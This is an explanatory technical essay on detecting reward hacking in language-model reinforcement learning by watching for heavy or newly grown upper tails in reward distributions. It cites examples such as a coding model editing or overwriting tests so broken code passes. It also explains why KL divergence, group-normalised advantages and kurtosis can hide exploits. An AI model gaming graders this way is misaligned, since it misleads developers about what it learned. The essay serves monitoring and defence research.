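# Heavy-tailed rewards as an early sign that a policy has found an exploit

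## Rewards, rollouts and tails: what the warning sign is

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a number, and the training algorithm makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Reward hacking happens when the high scores come from a flaw in the scoring procedure, such as when a coding model edits the tests so that its broken program passes. Often only a few attempts among thousands exploit the flaw at first, but the behavior becomes more common as training reinforces it. If those few attempts also score far above the rest, they stand out in the upper tail of the score distribution, which holds the largest values. A statistical test on that tail might then give a warning while the average score still looks normal.

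### From rollouts to advantages

Researchers call the model in training a *policy* because they treat it as a rule that gives each possible output a probability. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) write it as π(y | x), the conditional distribution of responses y to a prompt x. A *rollout* is one complete response drawn from that distribution, and it receives one reward.

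The designers care about the *true utility* of a rollout, how good it is by their own standard, but nobody can assess that for a million transcripts. Training therefore maximises a *proxy reward* that a machine can compute. This reward often comes from a reward model, a neural network that learns from people's choices between pairs of responses and then gives any new response a single number. In the pairwise model that Liu and colleagues describe, the choices give information only about differences between scores. Adding a constant to every score for a given prompt does not change how well the reward model fits those choices, so a raw score of 10 means nothing until one knows what other responses to that prompt receive.

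Other proxies come from a language model judge, often with a written rubric, or from a programmatic grader that runs unit tests or checks a final answer and typically returns 0 or 1. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes all of these as lossy compression. Very different behaviours, such as a valid proof and a fabricated argument, can get the same score.

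Training algorithms rarely use the raw reward. They use the *advantage*, a measure of how much better a rollout scored than expected, and the advantage sets how strongly the update reinforces that rollout. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the method of *DeepSeekMath* (2024), takes its expectation from a *group*, the set of rollouts on one prompt:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

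Suppose a grader scores eight rollouts on one coding problem as 0 or 1. If four pass, each pass has an advantage of +1 and each failure has −1. If only one passes, its advantage is about +2.6 and each failure has about −0.4. A rare success therefore gets more reinforcement than a common one. This helps when the lone success is a correct solution to a hard problem, but a cheat would get the same reinforcement.

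Most set-ups also hold the policy back. They subtract a *KL penalty*, which is a constant β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the current policy and a reference policy, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning:

maximise E[reward] − β · D(policy ‖ reference), where D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x))

The divergence is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the current one moves probability onto outputs that are unlikely under the reference. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) say in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that its main purpose is to limit the consequences of errors in the reward model. But a rare behavior barely changes the divergence, because the divergence is an average. The same paper gives an approximation in which raising one output from a tiny probability q to a share α adds about α log(α/q) to the divergence. With α at 0.3% and q at one in a million,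 that is 0.024. Multiplying by the β of 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* gives a penalty of about a thousandth of a reward point.

### Exploits and reward hacking

An *exploit* is a way to get high proxy reward without the true utility that the reward is meant to represent. Reward hacking means using an exploit, and the *hack rate* is the share of rollouts that use one.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition, which concerns pairs of reward functions. Write J₁(π) for the expected total reward of a policy π under the true reward, and J₂(π) for the same quantity under the proxy. The pair is hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

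J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Moving from π′ to π then raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. Their example is a cleaning robot whose owner values three clean rooms equally, while the proxy counts only the attic. Cleaning only the attic gives a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1, while cleaning only the bedroom and kitchen gives a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 2.

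Skalse and colleagues also prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, a pair of reward functions is unhackable only if one of them is constant. Nearly every practical proxy is therefore hackable in principle, and someone watching a training run wants to know whether the policy has found an exploit yet. The formal definition helps little with this because J averages over all of a policy's rollouts. A policy that cheats in three of a thousand attempts may well have a higher true utility than the previous version, because the other 997 got better.

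The average proxy reward is a poor guide too, because it also rises in runs where the policy hasn't found an exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a run on medical tasks that used rubric scores as the proxy and a separate "gold" score to stand in for true utility. The two rose together until about step 240. Then the gold score fell from its peak of 31.2%, while the proxy kept rising for another 360 steps and reached 72%.

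### Light and heavy tails

A tail alarm uses a different part of the same data. The 99th percentile, or 0.99 quantile, of a set of rewards is the value that 99% of them fall below, and the upper tail is whatever lies beyond some such high value. How fast the tail thins out is what separates one kind of distribution from another. In the definition that Kwa and colleagues use, a random quantity X is *heavy-tailed* if

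e^(tx) · P(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞, for every t > 0

A tail is *heavy* if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any decaying exponential curve as x grows. If some decaying exponential curve bounds this chance from above, the tail is *light*.

When x goes from 10 to 20, the chance of exceeding x drops by a factor of about 22,000 for an exponential distribution with mean 1, but only by a factor of 4 for a Pareto distribution with tail 1/x². Kwa and colleagues also mention that when two independent heavy-tailed draws have a large sum, the most likely explanation is that one draw was extreme and the other was ordinary.

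The *tail index*, written ξ, condenses the shape of the tail into one number. *A modeler's guide to extreme value software* (2022) sorts distributions by its sign. A positive ξ means a tail that falls like a power of x, zero means an exponential-type tail, and a negative ξ means a tail that stops at an upper limit. Familiar examples, all of them in *On distributionally robust extreme value analysis* (2016), are the Pareto distribution for positive ξ, the exponential and normal distributions for zero, and the uniform distribution on [0, 1] for negative ξ. (The sign of ξ and the formal definition do not quite line up. The log-normal distribution is heavy-tailed by the definition above and still has ξ = 0.)

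Rewards from a 0-or-1 grader have an upper limit, so they cannot be heavy-tailed. Strictly speaking, a reward model's rewards can't be either, because a finite context window allows only finitely many inputs. Kwa and colleagues therefore count a reward as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over the range it covers.

### Three exploits among 1,024 rollouts

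The hypothesis behind the alarm is a mixture of two distributions. Most rollouts draw their reward from an ordinary distribution F₀. A small share ε, the hack rate, draws from an exploit distribution F₁ that lies far higher:

F = (1 − ε) F₀ + ε F₁

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) models behaviour in much the same way. For each prompt, the simulator tracks the probabilities of a correct rollout, a hacking rollout and any other rollout, and updates them at every training step. In the coding runs, a policy that hacked very little at the start could find the exploit and amplify it quickly, while one with a higher initial hack rate could take far longer to reach a 50% hack rate. A small ε is therefore weak evidence that ε will stay small for long.

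A batch of 1,024 rollouts, the size used in *DeepSeekMath*, illustrates how a small ε affects the usual statistics. Suppose ordinary rewards follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, but in three rollouts the policy exploits a flaw and scores 10 each time. The hack rate is then about 0.3%.

| Typical value over 1,024 rollouts | No exploit | Three exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.00 | 0.03 |
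| 99th percentile | 2.33 | 2.45 |
| Average of the ten highest | 2.7 | 5.0 |
| Maximum | 3.2 | 10 |

The mean moves by less than its standard error of 0.031, so the shift cannot be distinguished from chance. The 99th percentile also barely moves, because about ten rollouts lie above it regardless, and the size of their rewards hardly affects it. The average of the ten highest rewards nearly doubles. The chance that the maximum of 1,024 ordinary rewards would reach 10 is below one in 10²⁰.

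The exploits also affect the update disproportionately. If a GRPO group of 64 contains one of them and 63 ordinary rollouts, the exploit's advantage is about 6.2, compared with about 2.3 for the best rollout in a group of 64 ordinary ones.

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) makes a related point about best-of-N selection, in which a system draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. At N = 64, roughly half of the winners come from the top percentile of scores. A defect confined to that percentile can therefore determine what users receive while shifting any average too little for a benchmark to flag. If a defect occupies the top share δ of scores, it is nearly invisible until N approaches 1/δ, which is about 340 rollouts for three exploits in 1,024.

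The batch in the table comes from a normal distribution plus a clump at 10, which formally has a light tail. A histogram would show a hump around 0, then a gap, then three isolated values. Many exploits probably produce this pattern, because a trick that works tends to earn the same reward each time. For example, a program that overwrites its own tests passes all of them. A smooth heavy tail is more plausible where the policy can keep raising its score by exploiting one flaw further. So "heavy-tailed" is partly a loose label for the warning sign, and a method that fits a smooth curve to the largest rewards may fit a separate clump badly.

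A second clump of rewards does not prove that the policy has found an exploit, however. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) examined the rewards of 1,024 responses to each of several maths questions, from a model that had only had supervised fine-tuning, and found two normal distributions with different means. The pattern appeared with all three reward models in the study. The paper suggests that it arises because reward models learn to push preferred and rejected responses apart. A clump is worrying if it is new, small, and well above the earlier rewards on the same prompt.

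The hypothesis also requires that F₁ lie above F₀. If a grader gives 1 to both honest solutions and cheats, no statistic of the scores can separate them. The cheating rollouts may still be unusual in other ways. For instance, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) detects hacked responses as outliers in a reward model's latent space, the internal numerical representation from which the model computes its score.

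### Vulnerability and symptom

People who connect heavy tails with reward hacking may mean either of two things. The first is a claim about the reward function, and it can be true before training starts. If the proxy reward is true utility plus an error, and the error is heavy-tailed over the reference policy's outputs, then some outputs have enormous scores without correspondingly high utility. Kwa and colleagues prove that a KL penalty may not prevent a policy from exploiting such outputs. A reward like this is *vulnerable*. The second is a claim about a run in progress. The upper tail of the rewards has grown since an earlier step, which may be a *symptom* that the policy has found an exploit. An alarm relies on this second claim, because a vulnerable reward may go unexploited for a whole run, and a policy can exploit a 0-or-1 grader, whose rewards have no heavy tail.

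The best direct evidence for the symptom comes from Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. They note that widely used open-source reward models often look roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts. Kwa and colleagues had found much the same when the reward model Starling 7B-alpha scored text from a Llama chat model. Zhang and colleagues then trained a small policy to attack a reward model of this general kind with raw token sequences, which can be gibberish. Under a KL penalty, the rewards developed an upper tail clearly heavier than that of a normal distribution. As the policy moved away from its reference, a second reward model that had no influence on training scored the outputs higher at first and then lower. Exploitation and a heavier tail therefore occurred together, as the symptom claim predicts.

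It is less clear how far this carries over to ordinary training. The comparison was with a normal distribution, and a tail can be heavier than that of a normal distribution without being heavy in the formal sense. The attack was also deliberate, and the reward model received only the response tokens, not the prompt. The warning sign might be much weaker when a policy drifts into an exploit while doing real tasks.

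The tail can also grow for good reasons. A policy that has just learned to solve a hard kind of problem will produce a few rollouts that score far above the rest. Skalse and colleagues cite a case from Half-Cheetah, a simulated running task, where training produced a cartwheeling motion that beat all earlier results by so much that it broke the simulator. That motion could be a superb new gait or an exploit of the simulated physics, depending on what the designers wanted, but the score is equally extreme either way.

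## What a heavy tail says about the reward function

To work out when a heavy tail makes a reward function vulnerable, Kwa and colleagues write the proxy reward of a rollout as

U = V + X

where V is its true utility and X is the error in the reward. Whether optimising U also raises V depends a great deal on how fast the upper tail of X thins out.

### The price of a rare, enormous reward

Theorem 1 of the paper applies to any heavy-tailed distribution Q with a finite mean. In practice, Q is the distribution of proxy rewards over the reference policy's rollouts. By the theorem, however high the target M and however small the KL budget ε, there is a distribution P whose mean exceeds M and whose KL divergence from Q is below ε.

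The proof constructs P from Q by choosing a threshold t and raising the total probability of rewards above t to c/t, for some constant c. It keeps the relative proportions among those high rewards and scales down the probabilities of all other rewards so that the total is still 1. The rewards above t then contribute at least (c/t) · t = c to the mean. P's KL divergence from Q is roughly (c/t) · log(1/Q(X > t)). For a heavy tail, log(1/Q(X > t)) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence goes to zero as t rises, while the contribution to the mean stays at c or more.

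For example, suppose rewards start at 1 and the chance of exceeding t is t⁻³. The mean is then 1.5, and the reference policy scores above 100 once in a million rollouts. Now let a new policy do so once in a hundred. The mean must rise by about 1 even if each of those rewards counts only as 100. They actually average 150, so it rises by about 1.5. In nats, the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural ones, the cost is

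0.01 · log(0.01 / 0.000001) + 0.99 · log(0.99 / 0.999999) ≈ 0.092 − 0.010 ≈ 0.08

Higher thresholds give the same gain for less:

| Threshold t | Chance of exceeding t, reference policy | Chance of exceeding t, new policy | Rise in mean reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.01 | 1.5 | 0.08 |
| 10,000 | 10⁻¹² | 0.0001 | 1.5 | 0.002 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.000001 | 1.5 | 0.00003 |

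By Theorem 2, however, if Q is light-tailed, a limit on the KL divergence also limits the mean, and the mean falls back to that of Q as the divergence goes to zero. Multiplying the probability of each reward x by e^(λx) and renormalising raises the mean with the least KL divergence. With a heavy tail the resulting mean is infinite for every positive λ, but with a light tail it is finite if λ is small enough. If rewards follow a standard normal distribution, raising the mean by 1 takes a KL divergence of at least 0.5 nats, and the method that achieves this minimum shifts the whole distribution. Getting the same rise by making 1% of rollouts score above 100 would take about 50 nats.

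Neither theorem assumes anything about how X and V are related. A further theorem extends the result from reward distributions to language models. It assumes that the reward depends only on the finished text and that each generation step only appends the chosen token. Under these assumptions, a policy can make rollouts more likely according to their reward alone, with no extra KL divergence.

If true utility is light-tailed and the error's tail is heavy enough to make the proxy reward heavy-tailed, some policies will have an arbitrarily high proxy reward and a KL divergence close to zero. Theorem 2, applied to V, implies that their true utility is hardly different from the reference policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being useful once people aim for it. The name slightly overstates the result, because the optimisation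 leaves true utility about where it was rather than lowering it.

The theorems also show only that such policies exist. Which policy a run ends up with depends on the training dynamics, and Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL divergence would grow together. They did produce the failure once, by planting an error in the reward. They trained the small language model Pythia 1B with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and treated a reward model's score as true utility. The proxy reward was that score plus a heavy-tailed error based on how often the word "the" appeared. The KL penalty was adjusted automatically toward a target divergence of 0.5. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text with somewhat too many "the"s. Later the proxy reward passed a billion and the completions filled up with the word, which clipping the rewards would have prevented.

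### Why average KL gives little warning

The table shows that KL divergence would be a poor way to detect exploits, even though a run with a KL penalty has to compute it anyway. The largest divergence among the three policies is 0.08, far below the 0.5 that the PPO experiment allowed.

In a batch of 1,024 rollouts, that policy would produce about ten rewards above 100. The reference policy would need nearly a thousand batches to produce one. The second policy, with its threshold at 10,000, is harder to detect because only about one batch in ten contains an extreme reward, and the other nine look normal. In the batch that does contain one, the maximum rises from its usual few points to over 10,000, and the mean rises by 10 or more. But the KL estimate rises by only about 0.02, because it averages logarithms of probability ratios, and the logarithm of a hundred-million-fold increase in probability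 is only about 18.

As an exploit becomes rarer and larger, the average KL divergence falls and the extreme value grows. Kwa and colleagues give a reason to expect this shift when a run caps the divergence. In their toy model, a policy can change the quality of its ordinary responses, how often it hacks, and how severe each hack is. Once the divergence reaches the cap, the proxy reward can rise further only if hacks become more severe and eitherhacks become rarer or ordinary responses get worse. They expect that the quality of ordinary responses would usually fall. An alarm might then register a fairly steady hack rate with growing extremes.

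A Rényi divergence of order 2 would respond more strongly than KL. Zhang and colleagues experiment with Rényi divergences as the penalty. This family has an order parameter α and includes KL as the limit α → 1. At order 2, the divergence is the logarithm of the average probability ratio between the new policy and the reference, taken over the new policy's rollouts. For the three policies in the table it is about 4.6, 9.2 and 13.8 nats, so it rises as the KL divergence falls. However, estimating it from a batch requires the batch to contain the rare rollout, which would already be visible in the maximum reward.

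### Selecting the highest rewards

The tail of the error also matters in settings without a KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues study a simpler kind of optimisation, which keeps only rollouts whose proxy reward is above a threshold t. Best-of-N selection is broadly similar. The important quantity is then the average true utility of the remaining rollouts as t rises.

A rollout with utility 2 needs an error above 98 to pass a reward threshold of 100, while a rollout with utility 0 needs an error above 100. If the chance of an error above x is x⁻³, the better rollout is only 1.06 times as likely to pass, so selection hardly favours it. If errors follow a standard normal distribution, it is about 10⁸⁶ times as likely to pass.

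Theorems 5 and 6 state this formally. Both assume that the error is independent of the utility and that the utility has a finite mean.

Theorem 5 covers heavy-tailed errors. It requires the error to be *subexponential*, a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed, which means that when the sum of two independent errors is very large, it is almost always because one of them is very large. The tail of the utility must also be lighter than that of the error by more than a factor of t. Then, as t grows, the average utility of the selected rollouts approaches that of all rollouts, so in the limit selection increases only the error.

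Theorem 6 covers errors with very light tails, meaning that the chance of an error above t + 1, divided by the chance of an error above t, goes to zero as t grows. Normal errors meet this condition. Under this condition, if the utility has no upper limit, the average utility of the selected rollouts grows without bound, so an imperfect proxy still works.

These results describe a limit, but simulations in the same paper suggest that the effect appears at realistic sample sizes. Kwa and colleagues drew utilities with twice the standard deviation of the errors and selected the sample with the highest proxy reward out of N, with N up to 65,536. With normal errors, utility kept rising as N grew. With log-normal or Student t errors, utility peaked at an N of roughly 100 to 1,000 in five of six combinations and then declined. Utility never rose meaningfully above zero with errors from the Lévy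 distribution, which has a tail so heavy that its mean is not finite.

Exponential errors fall between the cases the two theorems cover. With such errors, the better rollout in the example above would be e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely to pass, at any threshold. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) analyse this case in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, for a utility spread evenly between 0 and 1. Raising the threshold increases the average utility up to a point, after which the average stays constant. If the average error is 0.1, their formula gives a plateau of 0.90. They call this a *weak* Goodhart's law because further optimisation is useless, whereas under a *strong* one it is harmful.

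Power-law errors produce the strong version. As the threshold rises, average utility first increases, then falls sharply back to its level without selection. During the fall, proxy reward and utility are negatively correlated among the selected rollouts, because under a power law, the larger the error needed to clear a threshold, the further it overshoots on average. With a tail of x⁻³ and a threshold of 10, rollouts with utility 0 that pass do so by 5 points on average, while those with utility 1 pass by 4.5. The worse rollouts therefore tend to score slightly higher, which is a good reason to begin any inspection with the highest-scoring rollouts.

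El-Mhamdi and Hoang also give a rough guide to how early this can start. If proxy and utility have an overall correlation of 0.9, selecting more strictly than the top 49% may already be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is about 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995.

These results concern the tail of the error, but a training log contains only the observed reward U. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that when utility and error both have power-law tails, the heavier tail determines how the proxy correlates with utility among top scorers. The correlation turns negative if the error has the heavier tail and approaches 1 if the utility does, in which case the proxy gets better the harder one selects. A heavy tail in the observed reward is compatible with both cases, so it shows that a policy can reach extreme scores with little KL divergence, but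 not whether those scores are bad.

### How heavy the tails of reward models are

Kwa and colleagues checked two reward models in use in 2024, Starling 7B-alpha and a smaller one based on Pythia 1.4B. They used each to score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. They also had Llama 2 7B-chat generate 16,000 texts of up to 133 tokens, each continuing from five random tokens, and scored these with Starling.

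The Pythia model's rewards for random tokens looked approximately normal. Starling's were more ambiguous, with a heavier tail than a normal distribution and one conspicuous outlier. The Hill estimator, which calculates a tail index from the largest observations, stayed around 0.20 but fluctuated, whereas it should settle if the tail is truly heavy. For the Llama texts, which are much closer to what a real reference policy produces, Starling's rewards were roughly normal, with the longer tail on the low side, and the Hill estimates did not settle either.

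Since random sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, Kwa and colleagues also searched for high-scoring inputs with Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, a method from jailbreak research that repeatedly swaps tokens to raise a score. The best sequence it found scored about 2.2 and had a log-probability of −1,340 under the Llama model. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 in average reward, while its KL divergence from Llama would be 13.35 nats. With the same divergence, a policy could instead produce only the best one in 600,000 of Llama's ordinary responses. By this test, Starling allows nothing like the large reward gain at small KL divergence described in Theorem 1, although the search covered only a minute fraction of the possible inputs.

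Overall, the measured tails were consistent with light ones. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, points out that Kwa and colleagues neither fitted a parametric model of the tail nor checked whether their estimates were stable across thresholds. The sample could also miss a rare exploit. If the reference policy produces an exploit once in a million rollouts, the chance that 16,000 samples contain it is under 2%. The measurements are therefore decent evidence against a smooth power-law tail, which would already have been visible at moderate scores, but weak evidence against an isolated cluster of rewards far above the rest.

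More recent reward models give similar results. In *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, Li, Qian and Mou (2026) took partial answers by a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to a competition maths problem, sampled 5,000 completions of each, and scored them with Skywork-Reward-V2. In their two main examples, a normal curve fitted to the top 20% of rewards had R² values of 0.996 and 0.999. They also plotted the rewards for nine more partial answers as a broader check. However, a fit to the top 20% mostly reflects moderately high scores, and R² on this kind of plot is nearly always close to 1, so this method could miss a few stray values at the very top.

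*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used a reward model as a stand-in for true utility to score 8,192 responses to each of four prompts from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. The skewness of all four distributions was between −0.75 and −0.22, so the long tail was on the low side, as it was for Starling's scores on the Llama texts. Both studies sampled from models that had not been trained against the reward in question. Their results show what the distribution might look like at the start of a run, and it could be different after thousands of steps of training for high scores.

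Scores can also appear heavy-tailed because of the scale they are measured on. Zhou scored completions from four language models with a toxicity classifier, which returns a probability between 0 and 1. A standard fit to the top 5% of scores gave tail indices from 0.9 to 1.2, which would mean extremely heavy tails. A score with an upper limit can't have such tails, and the fit failed a formal test for three of the four models. Zhou then converted each probability s to log(s/(1 − s)), which removes the limits, and fitted the top 1%. The indices were then between −0.18 and 0, and all four fits passed.

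Researchers can also use the opposite conversion to create a heavy tail deliberately. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) estimates a tail index for each prompt to decide how aggressively to select among responses. Its rewards have a maximum of 1, so it applies the Hill estimator to 1/(1 − reward). Rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1 have an index of +1 on this scale, but −1 under the usual definition. A reported tail index is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the rewards were transformed.

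### Exploits under light tails

A reward can be exploitable even if its tail is certainly light, because the theoretical result that light tails are safe assumes the reward model's error is independent of the response's true quality. In practice, the size of the error probably depends on the kind of response. A reward model may judge competent answers accurately but badly misjudge gibberish or flattery.

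Kwa and colleagues construct a case in which utility and error both have light tails, yet optimising the proxy still stops raising utility. Utility follows a standard normal distribution. When it lies between −1 and 1, the error is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and otherwise the error is zero. The error averages zero at every level of utility, so the proxy is unbiased. A rollout can score above 6 by being truly outstanding, which happens about once in a billion, or by being mediocre with a lucky error, which happens about once in 800, so practically all top scorers are mediocre.

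The paper gives the limit of their average utility as 0, but it should be 1. A rollout at the upper end of the mediocre range needs a slightly smaller error to pass, and with normal errors, nearly all the rollouts that pass come from that end as the threshold rises. The example still supports the paper's point, because the average never exceeds 1, whereas under independence it would grow without bound.

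El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe a worse case of dependence, in which the error has power-law tails, with mean zero and the same variance at every level of utility, but the tail is heavier for worse outcomes. As the threshold rises, the average utility of the selected outcomes falls without limit. The dependence doesn't show up in the summary statistics that people usually check, because only the shape of the tail varies.

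In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the independence assumption more systematically. When utility and error are jointly normal and utility has the larger variance, dependence is fairly harmless. The correlation between proxy and utility among top scorers fades to zero, but utility keeps rising, a case they call *benign*. In their second case, utility is exponential and the error has a power-law tail and tends to be large when utility is small. Strong optimisation then drives utility to its minimum, and does so faster when the error has a lighter tail. If the density of the error falls as x⁻³ from 1 upward, utility at a high threshold m is about 1/m², and if it falls as x⁻⁵, about 1/m⁴. So when error and utility are dependent, a lighter tail does not necessarily mean a safer reward.

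There is evidence that this kind of link exists in current reward models. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-N selection as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring incorrect one. Suppose both kinds of answer have normally distributed rewards, with a higher mean for correct answers and a larger standard deviation for incorrect ones. Selection then improves accuracy at small N and ruins it at large N. The incorrect answers catch up at roughly

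N* = exp( (difference in means)² / (2 · (difference in standard deviations)²) )

If correct answers score 1 point higher than incorrect ones on average, and the standard deviations are 1 for correct and 1.3 for incorrect answers, N* is about 260.

Yano and colleagues used six highly ranked reward models to score 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs. Correct answers had the higher mean, while incorrect answers often had the larger variance. One of the smaller Skywork models was the main exception. The study examined selection among samples from a fixed model, where an incorrect answer that scores high by chance is less serious than a policy that has learned an exploit. Still, it shows that the conditions for reward hacking are common in reward models even without a heavy tail.

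In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain why mistakes about the highest-scoring responses matter so much during training. They assume that the proxy's scores have the right distribution, uniform between 0 and 1, but that it may rank responses incorrectly. The best policy under a KL penalty with coefficient β then gives a response with proxy score u a weight proportional to e^(u/β). At β = 0.1, the top 10% of the reference policy's responses make up 63% of the trained policy's output, and the top 1% make up almost 10%. If that top 1% consists of exploits, training raises the hack rate from 1% to nearly 10%.

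The KL divergence in this model is about 1.3 nats. It depends only on how strongly the policy favours high scores, so it is the same whether the highest-scoring responses are the best or the worst. This is a second reason why KL is a poor warning sign, and it applies to common exploits as well as rare ones.

*Chasing the Tail* used rubrics, with a strong language model as the reference judge. The initial rubrics agreed with the judge on 66.2% of response pairs from a weaker model, but on only 40.3% of pairs from a stronger one. Part of the gap may arise because two good responses are harder to tell apart and ties counted as errors. Because of the ties, the lower figure doesn't mean that the rubrics did worse than chance. Rewriting the rubrics to separate pairs of very good responses raised that figure to as much as 49.2%. Runs with the most thoroughly revised rubrics also went on for much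 longer before quality declined. Since every rubric score lay between 0 and 1, the mistakes on very good responses produced no extreme values that a tail statistic could detect.

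## Choosing which number to watch

A training program turns each rollout's score into several other numbers before it updates the policy, and an alarm could monitor the upper tail of any of them. The same exploit may produce a very large value for one of these numbers and an ordinary value for another.

The simplest candidate is the raw reward from the reward model, judge or grader. A second option is to subtract a baseline for the prompt, such as the average reward of earlier rollouts on it. The unnormalised advantage instead subtracts the mean reward of the current group. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) trains with this version, which comes from a GRPO variant called Dr.GRPO. Standard GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which gives the group-normalised advantage. The last candidate is the size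 of the gradient, meaning how much a rollout would change the policy's parameters.

Suppose that ordinary rollouts on some prompt score −4 and an exploit scores 6. As the exploit spreads through a group of eight, an exploiting rollout gets these values:

| Exploits in the group | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw reward | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Reward minus earlier baseline | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
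| Unnormalised advantage | 8.75 | 7.5 | 5 | 0 |
| Group-normalised advantage | 2.65 | 1.73 | 1.00 | 0 |

A raw reward of 6 stands out only if you know that this prompt usually gets −4. Subtracting the earlier baseline gives the full jump of 10 points, however many rollouts cheat. The unnormalised advantage starts almost as high, but the exploits raise the group mean that is subtracted from each reward, so the advantage falls to zero once the whole group cheats. The group-normalised advantage shrinks in the same way, and its starting value of 2.65 doesn't depend on the size of the jump.

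### The ceiling on normalised advantages

The 2.65 comes from Samuelson's inequality. In any set of n numbers, none lies more than √(n−1) standard deviations from the mean, if the standard deviation σ is the population version, which divides by n. To see why, suppose one number lies a distance d above the mean. The other n−1 deviations must then add up to −d, and their squares add up to at least d²/(n−1), the value they reach when all are equal. The squares of all n deviations add up to nσ², so

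nσ² ≥ d² + d²/(n−1) = d² · n/(n−1), and therefore d ≤ σ√(n−1)

The ceiling is 2.65 for groups of eight, 3.87 for groups of 16 and 7.94 for groups of 64. It is slightly lower in programs that divide by n−1 when computing the standard deviation, at 2.47 for groups of eight.

If seven rollouts in a group score 0 and one scores 1, the group-normalised advantage of the 1 is √7 ≈ 2.65. The advantage is the same if the single reward is 1,000 instead, because its distance from the mean and the standard deviation both grow a thousandfold. It is also the same if seven rollouts score 0.500 and one scores 0.501. No advantage in a group of eight can exceed √7, so group-normalised advantages cannot have a heavy tail, even if the rewards do.

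When k of n rollouts get the same high reward and the rest get the same lower one, each high scorer's advantage is √((n−k)/k). In a group of eight, that is 1.73 when two rollouts use the exploit and 1.0 when four do, so the signal weakens as the exploit spreads.

The earlier batch of 1,024 rollouts, with three exploits that scored 10, shows how much an alarm would lose by watching advantages. Suppose the program splits the batch into 128 groups of eight. If the exploits fall in different groups, each gets an advantage of about 2.56, while the highest advantage among the clean groups is typically about 2.4. If all three fall in the same group, none can get an advantage much above 1.3, which is less than the top-scoring rollout in a clean group usually gets. The second case is quite likely in practice, since every rollout on a problem can exploit the same flaw in its tests.

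In *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) show that as one reward in a group of n grows without limit, its advantage approaches √(n−1) and every other advantage approaches −1/√(n−1), so the differences between good and bad ordinary rollouts vanish. They tested this on 5,000 saved groups of 16 rewards by moving one reward in each group by 16 times the standard deviation of the whole data set. The typical group's standard deviation grew 27-fold, and the differences among the advantages of the other 15 rewards shrank to 3.6% of their original size.

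So the size of the exploit shows up in the group's standard deviation. Researchers can reconstruct the raw rewards from the advantages if the log also contains each group's mean and standard deviation, but not from the advantages alone.

Kurtosis, a common summary of how heavy the tails of a sample are, has a similar ceiling. It is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance, and it equals 3 for a normal distribution. Cox (2010), in *The limits of sample skewness and kurtosis*, reviews the result that a sample of n values cannot have a kurtosis above

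n − 2 + 1/(n−1)

which is about 6.1 for eight values. One exploit among seven equal rewards reaches this limit whatever its size. With two exploits the kurtosis is 2.3, which is already below that of a normal distribution, and with four it is 1, the lowest possible value.

Sample kurtosis can be far too low in larger samples too. Cox simulated 10,000 samples of 50 values from a log-normal distribution whose true kurtosis is about 114. The sample kurtosis averaged 11.8, and it can't exceed 48 with only 50 values. Kurtosis is more useful over a whole batch of raw rewards, where the three exploits among 1,024 rollouts would raise it from 3 to about 19. But comparing it between batches of different sizes is misleading.

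### Scores that lose their tail before anyone logs them

Going back to the raw reward helps only if it has a tail. Rewards from a 0-or-1 grader have no tail, but the pass rate on each problem can still jump, and the grader's intermediate results, such as how many tests ran and how long they took, may contain extreme values.

Other rewards have a heavy tail at first but lose it before they reach the training algorithm. Clipping replaces any reward above a limit with the limit, so with a limit of 5, rewards of 6, 10 and a billion all become 5. Squashing passes the score s through a function such as 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which turns 5 into 0.993 and 10 into 0.99995. Winsorising, which is closely related to clipping, moves extreme rewards to a chosen percentile. Li and colleagues mention winsorising and clipping the advantages after normalisation as existing ways to limit extremes.

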